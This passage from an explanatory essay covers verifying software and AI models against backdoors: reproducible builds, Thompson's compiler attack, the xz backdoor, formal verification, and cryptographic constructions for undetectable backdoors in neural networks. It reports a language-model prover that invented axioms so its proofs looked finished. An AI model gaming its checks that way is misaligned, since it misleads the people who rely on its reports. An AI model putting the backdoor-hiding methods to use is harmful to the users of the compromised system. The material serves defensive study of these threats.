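Inspection also destroys the chip, so a chip that passes can't be used. If the saboteur altered the master pattern that the factory uses to print every chip, one sample is enough to look for the change. If he altered only some chips, 30 clean samples support only the claim that fewer than one in ten is bad, even if the inspection is perfect.

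Above all, the examiner needs a design file that is free of backdoors. Dorschel and colleagues assume they have one, so they do not consider backdoors introduced by dishonest employees at the design company, sabotaged design software or malicious circuits bought from other firms. Such a backdoor would be in both the file and the chip, so the two would match. Puschner's team had the files because one of its members had designed the chips, but someone who buys a finished processor usually has no design file to compare it with. Software buyers face the same limit when they match a program to its source code.

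## Checking that a program matches its published source

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions that a computer runs. Most users install the compiled file even when the source is public. Even an expert review of every line of the source doesn't protect users if someone compiled their copy from different source or altered it afterwards.

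Intruders exploited this gap at SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages large networks. They broke into the machine that compiled its releases and made it swap in a modified source file during compilation. The source that the company's programmers worked on stayed clean. In 2020, as many as 18,000 customers installed the altered software, which carried SolarWinds's valid signature. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

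### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. Outsiders can then compile the source themselves and compare the hash of their file with the hash of the one users download. (For an AI model, this would mean repeating the training run, which is much harder.)

Most software doesn't compile to an identical file every time without extra work. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) begins its list of common causes with "timestamps, timestamps, timestamps". Many programs store the time of compilation, so two builds a second apart have different hashes. Others store the name of the folder they were compiled in, or depend on the time zone or the order in which the disk lists its files. Developers fix these problems one at a time, for example by replacing the time of compilation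 with the date of the last change to the source.

Debian, the version of Linux from the OpenSSL case, has worked on this for more than ten years. Independent rebuilders check its packages as follows:

1. When Debian's server compiles a package, it records the exact version of every tool and library it used.
2. A rebuilder fetches those versions from an archive and compiles the source with them.
3. The rebuilder compares the result with the file on Debian's download server. If they differ, a program called diffoscope shows where.

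In May 2026, Levsen reported that rebuilders had reproduced 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PCs in Debian's next release and 95.6% in the current one. They had reproduced only 82.7% of the packages in security updates to the current release, though just 15 source packages had failed. Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates much of this work, also runs a stress test that varies the build conditions, and 95.4% of packages in the next release pass it. Paul Gevers of Debian's release team thinks the rebuilders' test matters more to users, because it checks whether anyone can reproduce the files they actually install.

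Even a few packages that aren't reproducible could matter a lot, since an attacker needs only one. A sample machine in Levsen's slides had 2,268 packages, of which 60 were not reproducible. On 9 May 2026, Debian began blocking new packages that can't be reproduced, and existing ones that stop being reproducible, from entering its next release. Gevers (2026) announced the rule in *bits from the release team*. Maintainers can ask for exceptions.

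Other collections are much further behind. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a study of 12,180 popular releases of Python packages, in which two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files for only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. The researchers also wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be harmless. It accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source, but users have to trust its rules about which differences are harmless.

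Programs can also stop being reproducible over time. Another team tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that F-Droid, an app store for open-source software, had once reproduced. They could still compile 83%, and 94% of those were identical, so about 78% could still be reproduced. Most compilation failures came from missing components.

Rebuilding only helps if several people do it independently. Levsen, who presented Debian's service, questioned whether his audience should put all their trust in him. He counted five or six rebuilding services for Debian and asked others to set up more. Distributors can also interfere with these checks. In October 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal.

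### Thompson's compiler attack

Anyone who rebuilds a program from its source has to use a compiler, and the compiler might have a backdoor. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described such an attack in a 1984 lecture. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had raised the idea ten years earlier in a security evaluation for the US Air Force.

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, then use the old version to compile the new one. Thompson's attacker takes advantage of this:

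1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the new compiler, and restores the original source.

Anyone who now reads the source of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong. But the installed compiler adds the backdoor to the next compiler, which adds it to the one after that. Reproducible builds don't reveal this, because everyone who uses the poisoned compiler gets the same poisoned file.

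Criminals did something similar with Induc, a virus discovered in 2009. It altered a library in the programming tool Delphi so that every program compiled with that copy of Delphi carried the virus.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to detect Thompson's attack with a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler file, s its published source, and T a compiler from a different maker. Write X(s) for the file that compiler X produces from s. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the test goes like this:

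1. Compile s with A and check that the result is A again.
2. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B = T(s). Its bytes will differ from A's because T chooses different machine instructions, but it should behave as s specifies.
3. Compile s with B to get C = B(s).
4. Compare C with A, byte for byte.

If A is honest, A and B are two translations of the same source and must give the same output for the same input. So C = B(s) = A(s) = A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, it has instructions that don't come from s. T doesn't add them to B, so B doesn't add them to C, and C differs from A. The check in step 1 would miss the backdoor, because a compiler with the backdoor also reproduces itself.

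Wheeler proved that if the files match, A corresponds to s, provided certain conditions hold. The most important is that T compiles s correctly, so T must not contain a backdoor that recognizes s and inserts the same malicious code. T can have other backdoors, such as one that sabotages only login programs, and still work for this test. The computers must also run the steps and compare the files correctly.

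Breaking the other conditions mainly causes false alarms. The compiler must give the same output each time, and s must not rely on language features that T handles differently. When Wheeler first tried the method on a small C compiler, the files differed partly because the compiler left unused bytes in stored numbers unset. He later applied the method to GCC, the main compiler for Linux, and to a small compiler built to contain Thompson's attack, which the test detected.

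Nobody can prove that T doesn't share the backdoor, but users can make a shared backdoor very unlikely. They can choose an obscure compiler or one older than A as T, and repeat the test with several others. An attacker would need to have poisoned all of them in advance, each in a way that produces exactly the same file.

A match doesn't show that the source is free of backdoors. If s openly adds a password to login programs, C will equal A and both will have the backdoor. Even if a compiler's source is formally proven correct, someone still has to compile it.

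### Starting from 357 bytes

Users can also avoid relying on a ready-made compiler by building one up from a program small enough to check by hand. The usual starting point is hex0, which reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file and writes the corresponding bytes. One version for PCs is 357 bytes, so a person can check every byte against the processor's manual.

Developers use hex0 to build a slightly more capable program, and use that program to build an assembler, which translates the names of machine instructions into bytes. The assembler builds a compiler for a small part of the C language. Several larger compilers follow, then an old version of GCC, and finally a current one.

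In 2023 the developers of Guix, another version of Linux, announced that they could build more than 22,000 packages from this 357-byte program. They still needed a working Linux kernel and a much larger ready-made program to manage the builds. A related project, live-bootstrap, can start on an empty machine with a tiny kernel that people can also check by hand. It is most complete for older 32-bit PCs. Reproducible Builds (2025) reports a talk about the project at the WHY2025 hacker camp.

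These projects leave the processor and its built-in software unchecked. Someone also has to read the source of every program in the chain, and GCC alone has millions of lines. But the projects remove the hiding place that Thompson described, and a compiler built this way is a good choice for Wheeler's T.

### The xz backdoor

xz is a compression program found on most Linux systems. On 29 March 2024, Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, revealed that its two latest versions contained a backdoor in the library that other programs use. An account in the name of Jia Tan, which had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer, had published both versions.

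Whoever ran the account had split the backdoor into two parts. Most of the harmful code was in two compressed files that looked like test data, stored in the public repository where developers keep the source and its history. The other part was a line found only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that Linux distributors download. When a distributor compiled the archive, this line started a script that unpacked the harmful code and added it to the library.

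Debian and several other distributors had modified their server for SSH, the remote-login protocol, in a way that also loaded xz's library, which SSH itself doesn't need. The backdoor then replaced a function the server uses to check signatures at login. Filippo Valsorda and others later found that the backdoor runs commands only if they are signed with the attacker's private key. It was therefore a trapdoor that nobody else could have used, even after Freund published his findings.

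The checks described so far would have given different results:

| Check | Result for xz |
|---|---|
| Rebuild from the release archive | Match, with the backdoor in both files |
| Rebuild from the repository | Mismatch, because the line is missing |
| Compare the archive with the repository | A build file that is only in the archive |
| Read the repository | Two unreadable test files that no test used in version 5.6.0 |
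| Diverse double-compiling | Nothing, because the compiler was honest |

The rebuild from the archive would have matched because the script checked for distributors' build conditions. It added the code only on 64-bit PCs running Linux, with the usual compiler, and during a package build for Debian or for RPM, the format that Red Hat and others use. Debian's rebuilders copy Debian's conditions exactly, so they would have made the same backdoored library and confirmed that it was correct. An investigator who compiled the archive by hand would have got a clean library.

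Comparing the archive with the repository was the best chance of catching the backdoor before release. However, an extra file was not suspicious in itself, because release archives often contain build files that developers generate or copy from other projects. A reviewer would have had to compare the extra file with its original to notice the added line.

VCAligner, a tool described by Reproducible Builds, can do part of this work. It matches the contents of a release to the exact point in the repository's history that they came from. Its developers tested it on 2,984 Python packages. Version labels seemed to work for 85% of them, but the rest would have left auditors with more than 10.3 million changes to examine. VCAligner reduced this to under 65,000. It would not help if an attacker put the whole backdoor in the repository, as the owner of the Jia Tan account could have done. Presumably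 that attacker kept the crucial line out because more people read the repository than the release.

None of these checks caught the backdoor. Freund noticed that SSH logins on his Debian test systems were using a lot of processor time, and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first suspected Debian, then traced the delay to xz. By then, the new xz was mostly in pre-release versions of Linux distributions, so few users were exposed, though the backdoor might have reached many more if it hadn't slowed logins.

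### Britain's Huawei centre

Makers of commercial products usually keep their source secret, so outsiders can't rebuild their programs. The UK negotiated an exception with Huawei, the Chinese company that supplies much of the country's telephone network. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury to let British examiners study its products.

Huawei owns the centre, but the roughly 40 people who work there need the same security clearance as intelligence officers. The accountants Ernst & Young check every year that Huawei's headquarters doesn't interfere. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chairs an oversight board, and a Huawei executive is the deputy chair. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, Huawei approved the centre's new building to hold all of the company's source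 code.

For years, though, the examiners couldn't confirm that the source code they read matched the software on equipment in British networks. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* explains that Huawei could in theory have shown them clean code and shipped something else. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes the board as saying in 2018 that the NCSC wanted the centre to be able "to routinely show equivalence" between installed files and files built from the centre's own copy of the source. In a trial with four products, only one could so far be rebuilt to match the version Huawei distributed.

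The 2019 report blamed Huawei's build process. According to Converge Digest, the board found that the process had "no end-to-end integrity" and used outdated tools, some of which gave different results each time. There were also too many versions. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* counted five versions of Huawei's 5G base station among four British operators, and the centre had to analyse different code for each operator.

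By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds to their source. The NCSC still called this "a bespoke project" and doubted that Huawei could keep it up. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* says that another year's work again produced eight matching builds. It also says that Huawei had promised matching files for all official releases of its network products sold in the UK from December 2020, ten years after the centre opened.

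The board's conclusions became more cautious over the same period. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* assured the government that any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks "have been sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 the board could provide "only limited assurance" that they had been. In 2019 and 2020 it gave only limited assurance that all such risks "can be sufficiently mitigated long-term".

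The examiners had found many serious vulnerabilities, which they attributed to poor engineering, and the board did not accuse Huawei of planting a backdoor. The NCSC wrote that it did not believe the defects were the result of Chinese state interference. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) quoted that sentence in the company's defence. The sentence covers only the defects the examiners found, so it can't rule out a backdoor in files they had not matched to any source.

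Auditing a company's procedures is much less demanding than comparing its files. In March 2020, the *Huawei RAN NESAS Audit Report Summary Report* from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, rated Huawei compliant on automated builds and on control of the build environment for its 4G and 5G base stations. Six months later, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei had significantly improved the build process for specific products used in the UK, but that problems remained and the NCSC was not yet confident that the improvement would last.

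Huawei's rivals might not have done better. John Gilmore, a veteran free-software programmer, thought the centre was finding "typical industry-wide security issues" (Gilmore, 2020, in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*). The UK had no comparable centre for Ericsson or Nokia, so the public evidence can't show whether their files matched their source code.

In July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027, although the examiners had not found a backdoor. New American sanctions were forcing Huawei to change its components, and the NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance about some of the resulting products.

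### Other vendors' source-viewing centres

Several companies let governments read their source code in supervised rooms. Microsoft has run such a programme since 2003 and opened centres in Brussels, Singapore, Beijing and elsewhere after the Snowden disclosures. Huawei opened one in Brussels in 2019. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky opened its first in Zurich in 2018.

The companies argue that these centres let customers look for backdoors without exposing trade secrets to competitors or unpatched flaws to criminals. That is a reasonable argument for the centres, and a company that expects visitors runs some risk of being caught if it plants an obvious backdoor. But a short visit proves very little. Windows has an estimated 50 million lines of code, and a careful reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years, to read them all. Even HCSEC, which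 had permanent staff and its own tools, struggled to match the code to the product.

Kaspersky says visitors can compile its source and compare the result with the released program, which goes further than most such offers. The US government still banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024, citing Russia's power over the company rather than any backdoor it had found. Kaspersky replied that it had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products, and that the decision was based on politics and theoretical concerns.

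Both sides had a point. The government published no evidence of a backdoor, but a successful comparison covers only the version that visitors compiled. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and downloads updates many times a day, so a company under pressure could send a harmful update to a few chosen customers after passing every check. To prevent this, an independent party would have to rebuild each update before customers installed it, and customers would need a way to confirm that they all received the same file.

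## What formal verification proves

Rebuilding a program shows which source code it came from, but not whether that source contains a backdoor, and nobody can reliably check millions of lines by reading them. In formal verification, people instead prove mathematically that the program meets its specification for every permitted input, and a computer checks each step of the proof.

### Covering every input

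Cryptographic programs often have to pick one of two 64-bit numbers, x or y, without revealing the choice through timing. If a bit b is 1, the function should return x, and if b is 0, it should return y. A common program for this computes y ⊕ (m AND (x ⊕ y)), where m is 64 copies of b. There are 2^129 possible inputs, but the proof needs only two cases:

1. If b = 0, m is all zeros, so the part in brackets is 0 and the result is y.
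2. If b = 1, m is all ones, so the part in brackets is x ⊕ y and the result is y ⊕ x ⊕ y = x.

Suppose a saboteur adds a line that returns 0 whenever x equals a secret non-zero number k. Random tests would almost certainly miss it, but a proof attempt would fail at the second case, because the program returns 0 for x = k and the specification requires k. The program no longer meets its specification, so a sound checker can't accept any proof that it does.

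Programmers have verified much larger systems in this way. HACL* is a library of cryptographic functions written in F*, a language for writing programs and proofs about them, and translated to C. Fiat-Crypto generates code for the arithmetic used in elliptic-curve cryptography. seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating system core that isolates programs from one another.

| System | What its developers proved | Some users |
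|---|---|---|
| HACL* | Functions give the specified outputs, stay within their own memory and follow the same steps whatever the secrets are | Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python |
| Fiat-Crypto | Generated code computes correctly modulo a given prime | Chrome, the Go language, the Linux kernel |
| seL4 | The C code behaves as specified and, on some processors, so does the compiled file | Military systems, cars made by the Chinese company NIO |

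These proofs cover only part of what users run. Firefox as a whole is unverified, and so is most of the software that runs on seL4. HACL* doesn't cover all the arithmetic in common cryptography. According to *GCD* (2026), which fixes and verifies a routine in Go, HACL*'s methods for computing inverses are too limited to generate keys for RSA, an older public-key system.

Proofs are also expensive. The first seL4 proof, finished in 2009, needed about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C.

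### What users still have to trust

Users have to trust the specification most of all, since the proof only shows that the program matches it. They also have to trust the proof checker. Some checkers accept a proof only if a small core program can check every step, while F* leaves many steps to a large automatic solver. Developers have occasionally found bugs that let a checker accept a false statement.

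The proof also assumes that the processor works as its manual describes, so it can't reveal a chip with altered transistors. The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware and the code that starts the machine are correct.

Finally, unverified software may come between the proof and the running program. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen, a company that builds on HACL*, lists what its users must trust: F*, the tool that translates F* to C, the C compiler, and any system libraries or other unverified code.

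Proofs can also rest on axioms, statements that the checker accepts without proof. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system in which a language model writes the proofs. An early version reported 97.1% of one library as finished, but an audit found that 11 of its proofs rested on invented axioms. Another five silently broke other parts of the library. The rules against cheating were only in the model's instructions, and no program enforced them.

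### Recent flaws in verified libraries

Cryspen also makes libcrux, a library in the Rust programming language that combines HACL* code with newly verified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reported 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in code that nobody had verified, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs.

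One of the nine bugs affected ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A valid signature contains numbers that must stay below a limit, which is 130,994 in the smallest version. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) shows that libcrux used 262,066 instead. The signature format can't hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. As a result, libcrux accepted some signatures that other programs would reject, though Symbolic Software didn't demonstrate a forgery. A programmer introduced the mistake in January 2025 by writing a 2 instead of a 1, and Cryspen fixed it in March 2026.

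Another flaw was in the proofs' specification. A function that was supposed to multiply x by y multiplied x by itself. The checker didn't detect the error because the developers had hidden the definition from the solver and given it unproved statements about multiplication instead. One of these statements, that multiplying by zero gives zero, is false under the faulty definition, which makes 3 times 0 equal 9.

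Symbolic Software's conclusion that every proof built on this file is worthless seems too strong. The unproved statements describe ordinary multiplication, so a proof that uses only those could still reach a true conclusion. The error also had no effect on signatures, because the processor multiplied correctly. But the checker couldn't rule out the contradiction, which is the kind of error it is supposed to catch.

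The two companies disagree about what counts as verified. Cryspen wrote in February 2026 that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", and acknowledged that parts of libcrux were still unverified. Symbolic Software (2026) disputes this. Kobeissi, who runs Symbolic Software, has an interest in the outcome because his company has published a competing library. But his examples are specific enough to check, and Cryspen credited the discoverer of two of the ML-DSA bugs when it fixed them. Cryspen's sentence may be defensible if "code" means only the running program, but a customer who reads "formally verified" would hardly expect a wrong specification.

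None of this suggests sabotage, and Symbolic Software thinks the multiplication error was probably a copying mistake. But the cases show that the easiest place for a saboteur to put a backdoor in a verified library is in code outside the proof. The saboteur could very easily claim that a 2 in place of a 1 was a mistake.

Verification also catches bugs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) found one in a Rust version of the SHA-3 hash function in Microsoft's SymCrypt library. When a program requested output in several pieces and one request started partway through an eight-byte block, the function overwrote some of its own output. The function always worked when a program made a single request, but ML-KEM makes several. SymCrypt's developers found the same bug independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations.

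### A verified Dual EC would keep its trapdoor

Even if someone proves that a Dual EC program follows the standard exactly, the holder of d can still predict its output, because the trapdoor is in the specification.

Such a proof would still have helped Juniper's customers. If the specification had required Juniper's original Q, the proof would have failed for the intruder's version. Trying to prove that the second generator processed the output would also have exposed the loop that never ran. But neither proof could have shown where the original Q came from.

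To address that question, cryptographers need a security proof, which is a theorem about the specification. For a random number generator, it usually means showing that no efficient program D can distinguish the output from truly random bits:

|Pr[D(output) = 1] − Pr[D(random bits) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where ε is negligibly small.

For Dual EC with fixed points P and Q, it is false that no efficient program can predict the output. Some number d satisfies P = dQ, so an efficient program with that d written into it exists and can recover the state and predict the output. This is true even if nobody knows how to write that program. A security proof can avoid the problem by assuming that Q is chosen at random, so that any program written beforehand is unlikely to contain the right d.

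Daniel Brown of Certicom published a proof of this kind in 2006. It assumed that Q was random, and Brown warned that an adversary might otherwise know d. It also assumed that the shortened x-coordinates look random, which is false if the generator drops only 16 bits. So the proof didn't show that Dual EC was safe, but its assumptions gave readers a reason to ask how the NSA had chosen Q.

### A generator with both kinds of proof

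HMAC-DRBG, one of the three generators still in NIST's standard, has no points P and Q. It stores a secret key K and a value V, and uses HMAC, a way of hashing data together with a key. To produce output, it replaces V with HMAC(K, V) and outputs the new V. At the end of each request, it computes a new K and V.

*Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (Ye, Green and colleagues, 2017) gives a precise specification of the random number generator HMAC-DRBG and proves that its output looks random. It also proves that the C code in mbedTLS, a library common in small devices, meets the specification, and combines this with an existing proof that a particular C compiler translates correctly. The proof assistant Coq checked every part.

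The security proof starts with the real generator and replaces its HMAC results with random numbers one step at a time, until all the output is random and D can only guess. If no step changes D's chance of success by more than ε, then q steps change it by at most qε. With ε = 2^−100, for example, a million steps change it by less than 2^−80.

The title of Schneier on Security's *Proof that HMAC-DRBG has No Back Doors* (2017) slightly overstates the theorem. The proof assumes that the seed is unpredictable and that HMAC with a secret key behaves like a random function. HMAC usually uses SHA-256, which the NSA designed, and a secret weakness in that hash function could make the second assumption false. But this is a much better assumption than the one Dual EC needs, because cryptographers have studied SHA-256 for 25 years and nobody has shown that it has a secret number like d.

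The theorem also covers only the property it states. In 2019 Joanne Woodage and Dan Shumow considered an attacker who steals the generator's state just after a request without additional input. The stolen state contains the new K and the new V, and V equals HMAC(K, last output), so the attacker can check a guess at the last output. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumes that the state stays secret. The proof also doesn't extend to the compiled code if users compile mbedTLS with an ordinary compiler.

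### Writing down "no trigger" for a neural network

An image classifier has no complete specification, but an examiner can still try to prove that it has no trigger of a certain kind. Let N(x) be the label that the network gives image x, and x[s, p] be the same image with a small patch s at position p. The strongest claim would be

N(x[s, p]) = N(x) for every image x, patch s and position p.

This is too much to ask, because a patch can cover the stroke that distinguishes one handwritten digit from another. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, therefore use a weaker claim. For every patch s, position p and target label t,

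Pr[N(x[s, p]) = t] < θ,

where x is a random image from a test set. With θ = 0.9, this means that no single patch in a fixed position sends 90% of images to the same label.

There are 256^9 possible grey patches of 3×3 pixels, and each can sit in 676 positions in a 28×28 image, which makes about 3 × 10^24 combinations. That is too many to test one by one, so a proof has to handle them together.

### Why the proofs are hard to find

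Many networks are built from neurons that add up their inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and output the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This last step is called ReLU. Such neurons can encode logic puzzles. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 for false or 1 for true, and a puzzle has the condition "a or c or not b". The neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network can have one such neuron for each condition and add up their outputs to get the number of failed conditions.

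The inputs might also take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.4. The term x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring a second sum, made up of these terms, to be 0 rules out the values in between. Some input then makes both sums 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

With three terms in each condition, this is the 3-SAT problem. Every known method for solving it takes exponential time in the worst case, so a verifier that was fast on every network would be a major discovery in computer science.

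Real networks are often easier to verify. A verifier typically calculates a range for each neuron, which must contain every value the neuron can take. If the ranges show that the network can never output the target label, the proof is complete. But the ranges can be too wide to show this. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, a verifier that treats the two terms of x − x separately gets a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. When the ranges are too wide, the verifier has to split the problem into cases, such as one neuron being on or off, and n undecided neurons can give up to 2^n cases.

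### What Pham and Sun verified

Pham and Sun let the pixels under the patch take any value and calculate bounds for the rest of the network. They then look for a patch that works on several images at once. Their solver can prove that no such patch exists for that set of images.

A statistical test extends the results from sets of images to an overall success rate. A trigger that works on 90% of images has a 0.9^5, or 59%, chance of working on every image in a random set of five. So if the verifier can prove, for well over 41% of such sets, that no trigger of a given size works on all five images, that is strong evidence that no trigger of that size reaches a 90% success rate. For one network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, the test took between 95 and 188 rounds for each target label.

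The tests covered 51 networks that read handwritten digits. Of these, 45 had three to five hidden layers with 10 to 50 neurons per layer, and the largest of the 45 had only about 50,000 weights. The other six networks were larger.

- For each network and each of the ten labels, they tried to prove that no 3×3 patch could send all of the usable images among the first 100 in the test set to that label. They succeeded in 455 of 510 cases, or 89%.
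- They tried the harder claims, with success rates of 80% and 90%, on only six small networks. At 90% and with five images per set, they cleared three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. Many of the checks at 80% ran out of time after up to ten hours.
- In one cleanly trained network, they found two patches that worked on at least 80% of images, another example of a natural backdoor.

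The 89% is less reassuring than it looks, because a model could pass that test even if a patch worked on 99 of 100 images. The second test is closer to what a buyer needs, but it does not rule out a trigger that works half the time, a slightly larger patch, or a trigger that changes with the picture. Pham and Sun exclude most triggers that change with the picture because the problem is much harder and not yet clearly defined.

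### The largest networks so far

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 claims about it.

These claims were far narrower than a claim that a model has no backdoor. Each covered only limited changes to one picture, sometimes to a single pixel and sometimes to all of them. A proof that one photograph of a cat keeps its label under such changes is no evidence about how the model labels other photographs with a red square added.

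The networks closer to language models were tiny. The competition's two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, had two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. Its text classifiers had about 4,000 weights. Their input was 30 numbers that a separate, unverified language model had computed from a sentence.

Results were better on the puzzle networks. Four tools solved all 100 of them, with up to 100 variables, so some problems can be solved despite worst-case hardness.

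Verification tools can also give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from one tool and 58 from another, but only one from the winning tool. The researchers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding is a more subtle problem. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In ordinary double precision, 10^17 + 1 − 10^17 evaluates to 0 instead of 1. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues used rounding errors to hide a backdoor from a verifier that was supposed to be exact. A small random change to the weights defeated their attack, but they expected that other attacks were possible.

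### Could AI systems come with guarantees?

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others argued that developers of powerful AI should aim for "guaranteed safe" systems. Their proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the system acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification. They argue that a proof could cover every situation a powerful system will encounter, which tests can't do.

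The best argument for this approach is that people can check a model's work without trusting the model or whoever trained it. A model with a backdoor could write a program together with a proof, and a small, trusted checker would reject the program if it violated the specification. CryptoProver already produces proofs about real cryptographic code, but it has also invented axioms, so the checker must enforce the rules mechanically.

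Critics reply that nobody has a full specification of harmless language or code. Even a router's login page can meet the specification "accept the owner's password" while also accepting a secret string. To rule that out, the specification must also say to accept nothing else. An engineer can think of that for a password check, but nobody can list everything that medical advice or a thousand lines of new software must not do.

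The formula for image patches doesn't carry over to language either. It requires the answer to stay the same when someone adds the trigger, but adding the word "not" to a question should often change the answer. An examiner would need to define which changes to the answer are legitimate for every possible phrase and question.

The critics are right about general-purpose language models, at least for now. The proposal is more convincing for narrow tasks, such as proving that a program written by a model can't open files outside one folder. That would stop a backdoored model from using the program to steal other files, but the model could still put false information in the files it is allowed to change.

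## Why some neural-network backdoors may be impossible to detect

Because proofs about neural networks cover only small networks or narrow claims, buyers have to test a model or study its weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir show that both can fail. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The model does well on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key. For a fee, it uses the key to tell applicants how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

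### The examiner's game

The four researchers define "undetectable" by comparing a backdoored model with an honest one. The comparison works as a game between a model maker and an examiner:

1. The maker tosses a coin. On heads, the maker trains a model by an agreed procedure. On tails, the maker uses a dishonest procedure that also produces a key to a backdoor.
2. The examiner gets the model without the key and guesses which procedure the maker used.

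As in the security proof for a random number generator, the advantage of the examiner's program is the difference between two probabilities, here the probability that it flags a backdoored model and the probability that it flags a clean one. A program that flags 30% of each has an advantage of 0, so its flags don't help the examiner tell them apart. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient program has a negligible advantage.

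A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one by choosing inputs and observing outputs. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even when the program can also inspect the model's architecture and weights. An accuracy test is an efficient program, so an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably reduce a model's accuracy.

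### A trigger that contains a signature

The black-box theorem is that a dishonest maker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any model, whatever the training procedure. The backdoored model checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it answers as the original model would. The attacker, who has the private key, can turn any input into a trigger by changing a small part of it.

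If an examiner without the key found an input on which the two models differ, that input would have to contain a valid signature, so the examiner would have forged one. If forging signatures is infeasible, finding such an input is too, and both models will give the same output on every input the examiner tries. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures need the same assumption.

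An examiner who can read the weights may notice the part that checks signatures, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is hidden. But the examiner still can't produce a trigger, because that requires the private key and the model contains only the public key. Seeing earlier triggers doesn't help, since a signature on one message isn't valid for another. The xz backdoor also used signatures to protect its commands.

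Further training may not remove such a backdoor. The researchers prove that anyone can convert a network into a somewhat larger one that computes the same function but does not change under ordinary training steps. But a buyer would presumably become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

### Rigging the random numbers

White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, and the 2022 proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer. In one of these designs, called random Fourier features, each hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by random weights drawn from a bell curve, adds the results and a random offset together, and takes the cosine. Training leaves these random weights unchanged and sets only how much each neuron counts in a final sum. The sign of that sum is the model's answer.

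The dishonest maker follows this procedure on the agreed data but draws the random weights from a source with a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input then reverses the sign of every neuron's output. Suppose three neurons output 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, and training has given them the weights 1, 2 and 1. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.7. With the signs reversed it is −0.7, so the answer flips. This works with any weights that training produces, so the maker can do the training honestly.

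According to the theorem, distinguishing the rigged weights from honestly generated ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently, and the security of ML-KEM depends on related problems being hard. The guarantee holds even if the examiner has the training data and the random numbers used in training. Someone who verifies the training run would therefore also have to control where those numbers come from.

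The attacker can lose exclusive use of this backdoor, because every trigger is an ordinary input plus the key. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version to get the key.

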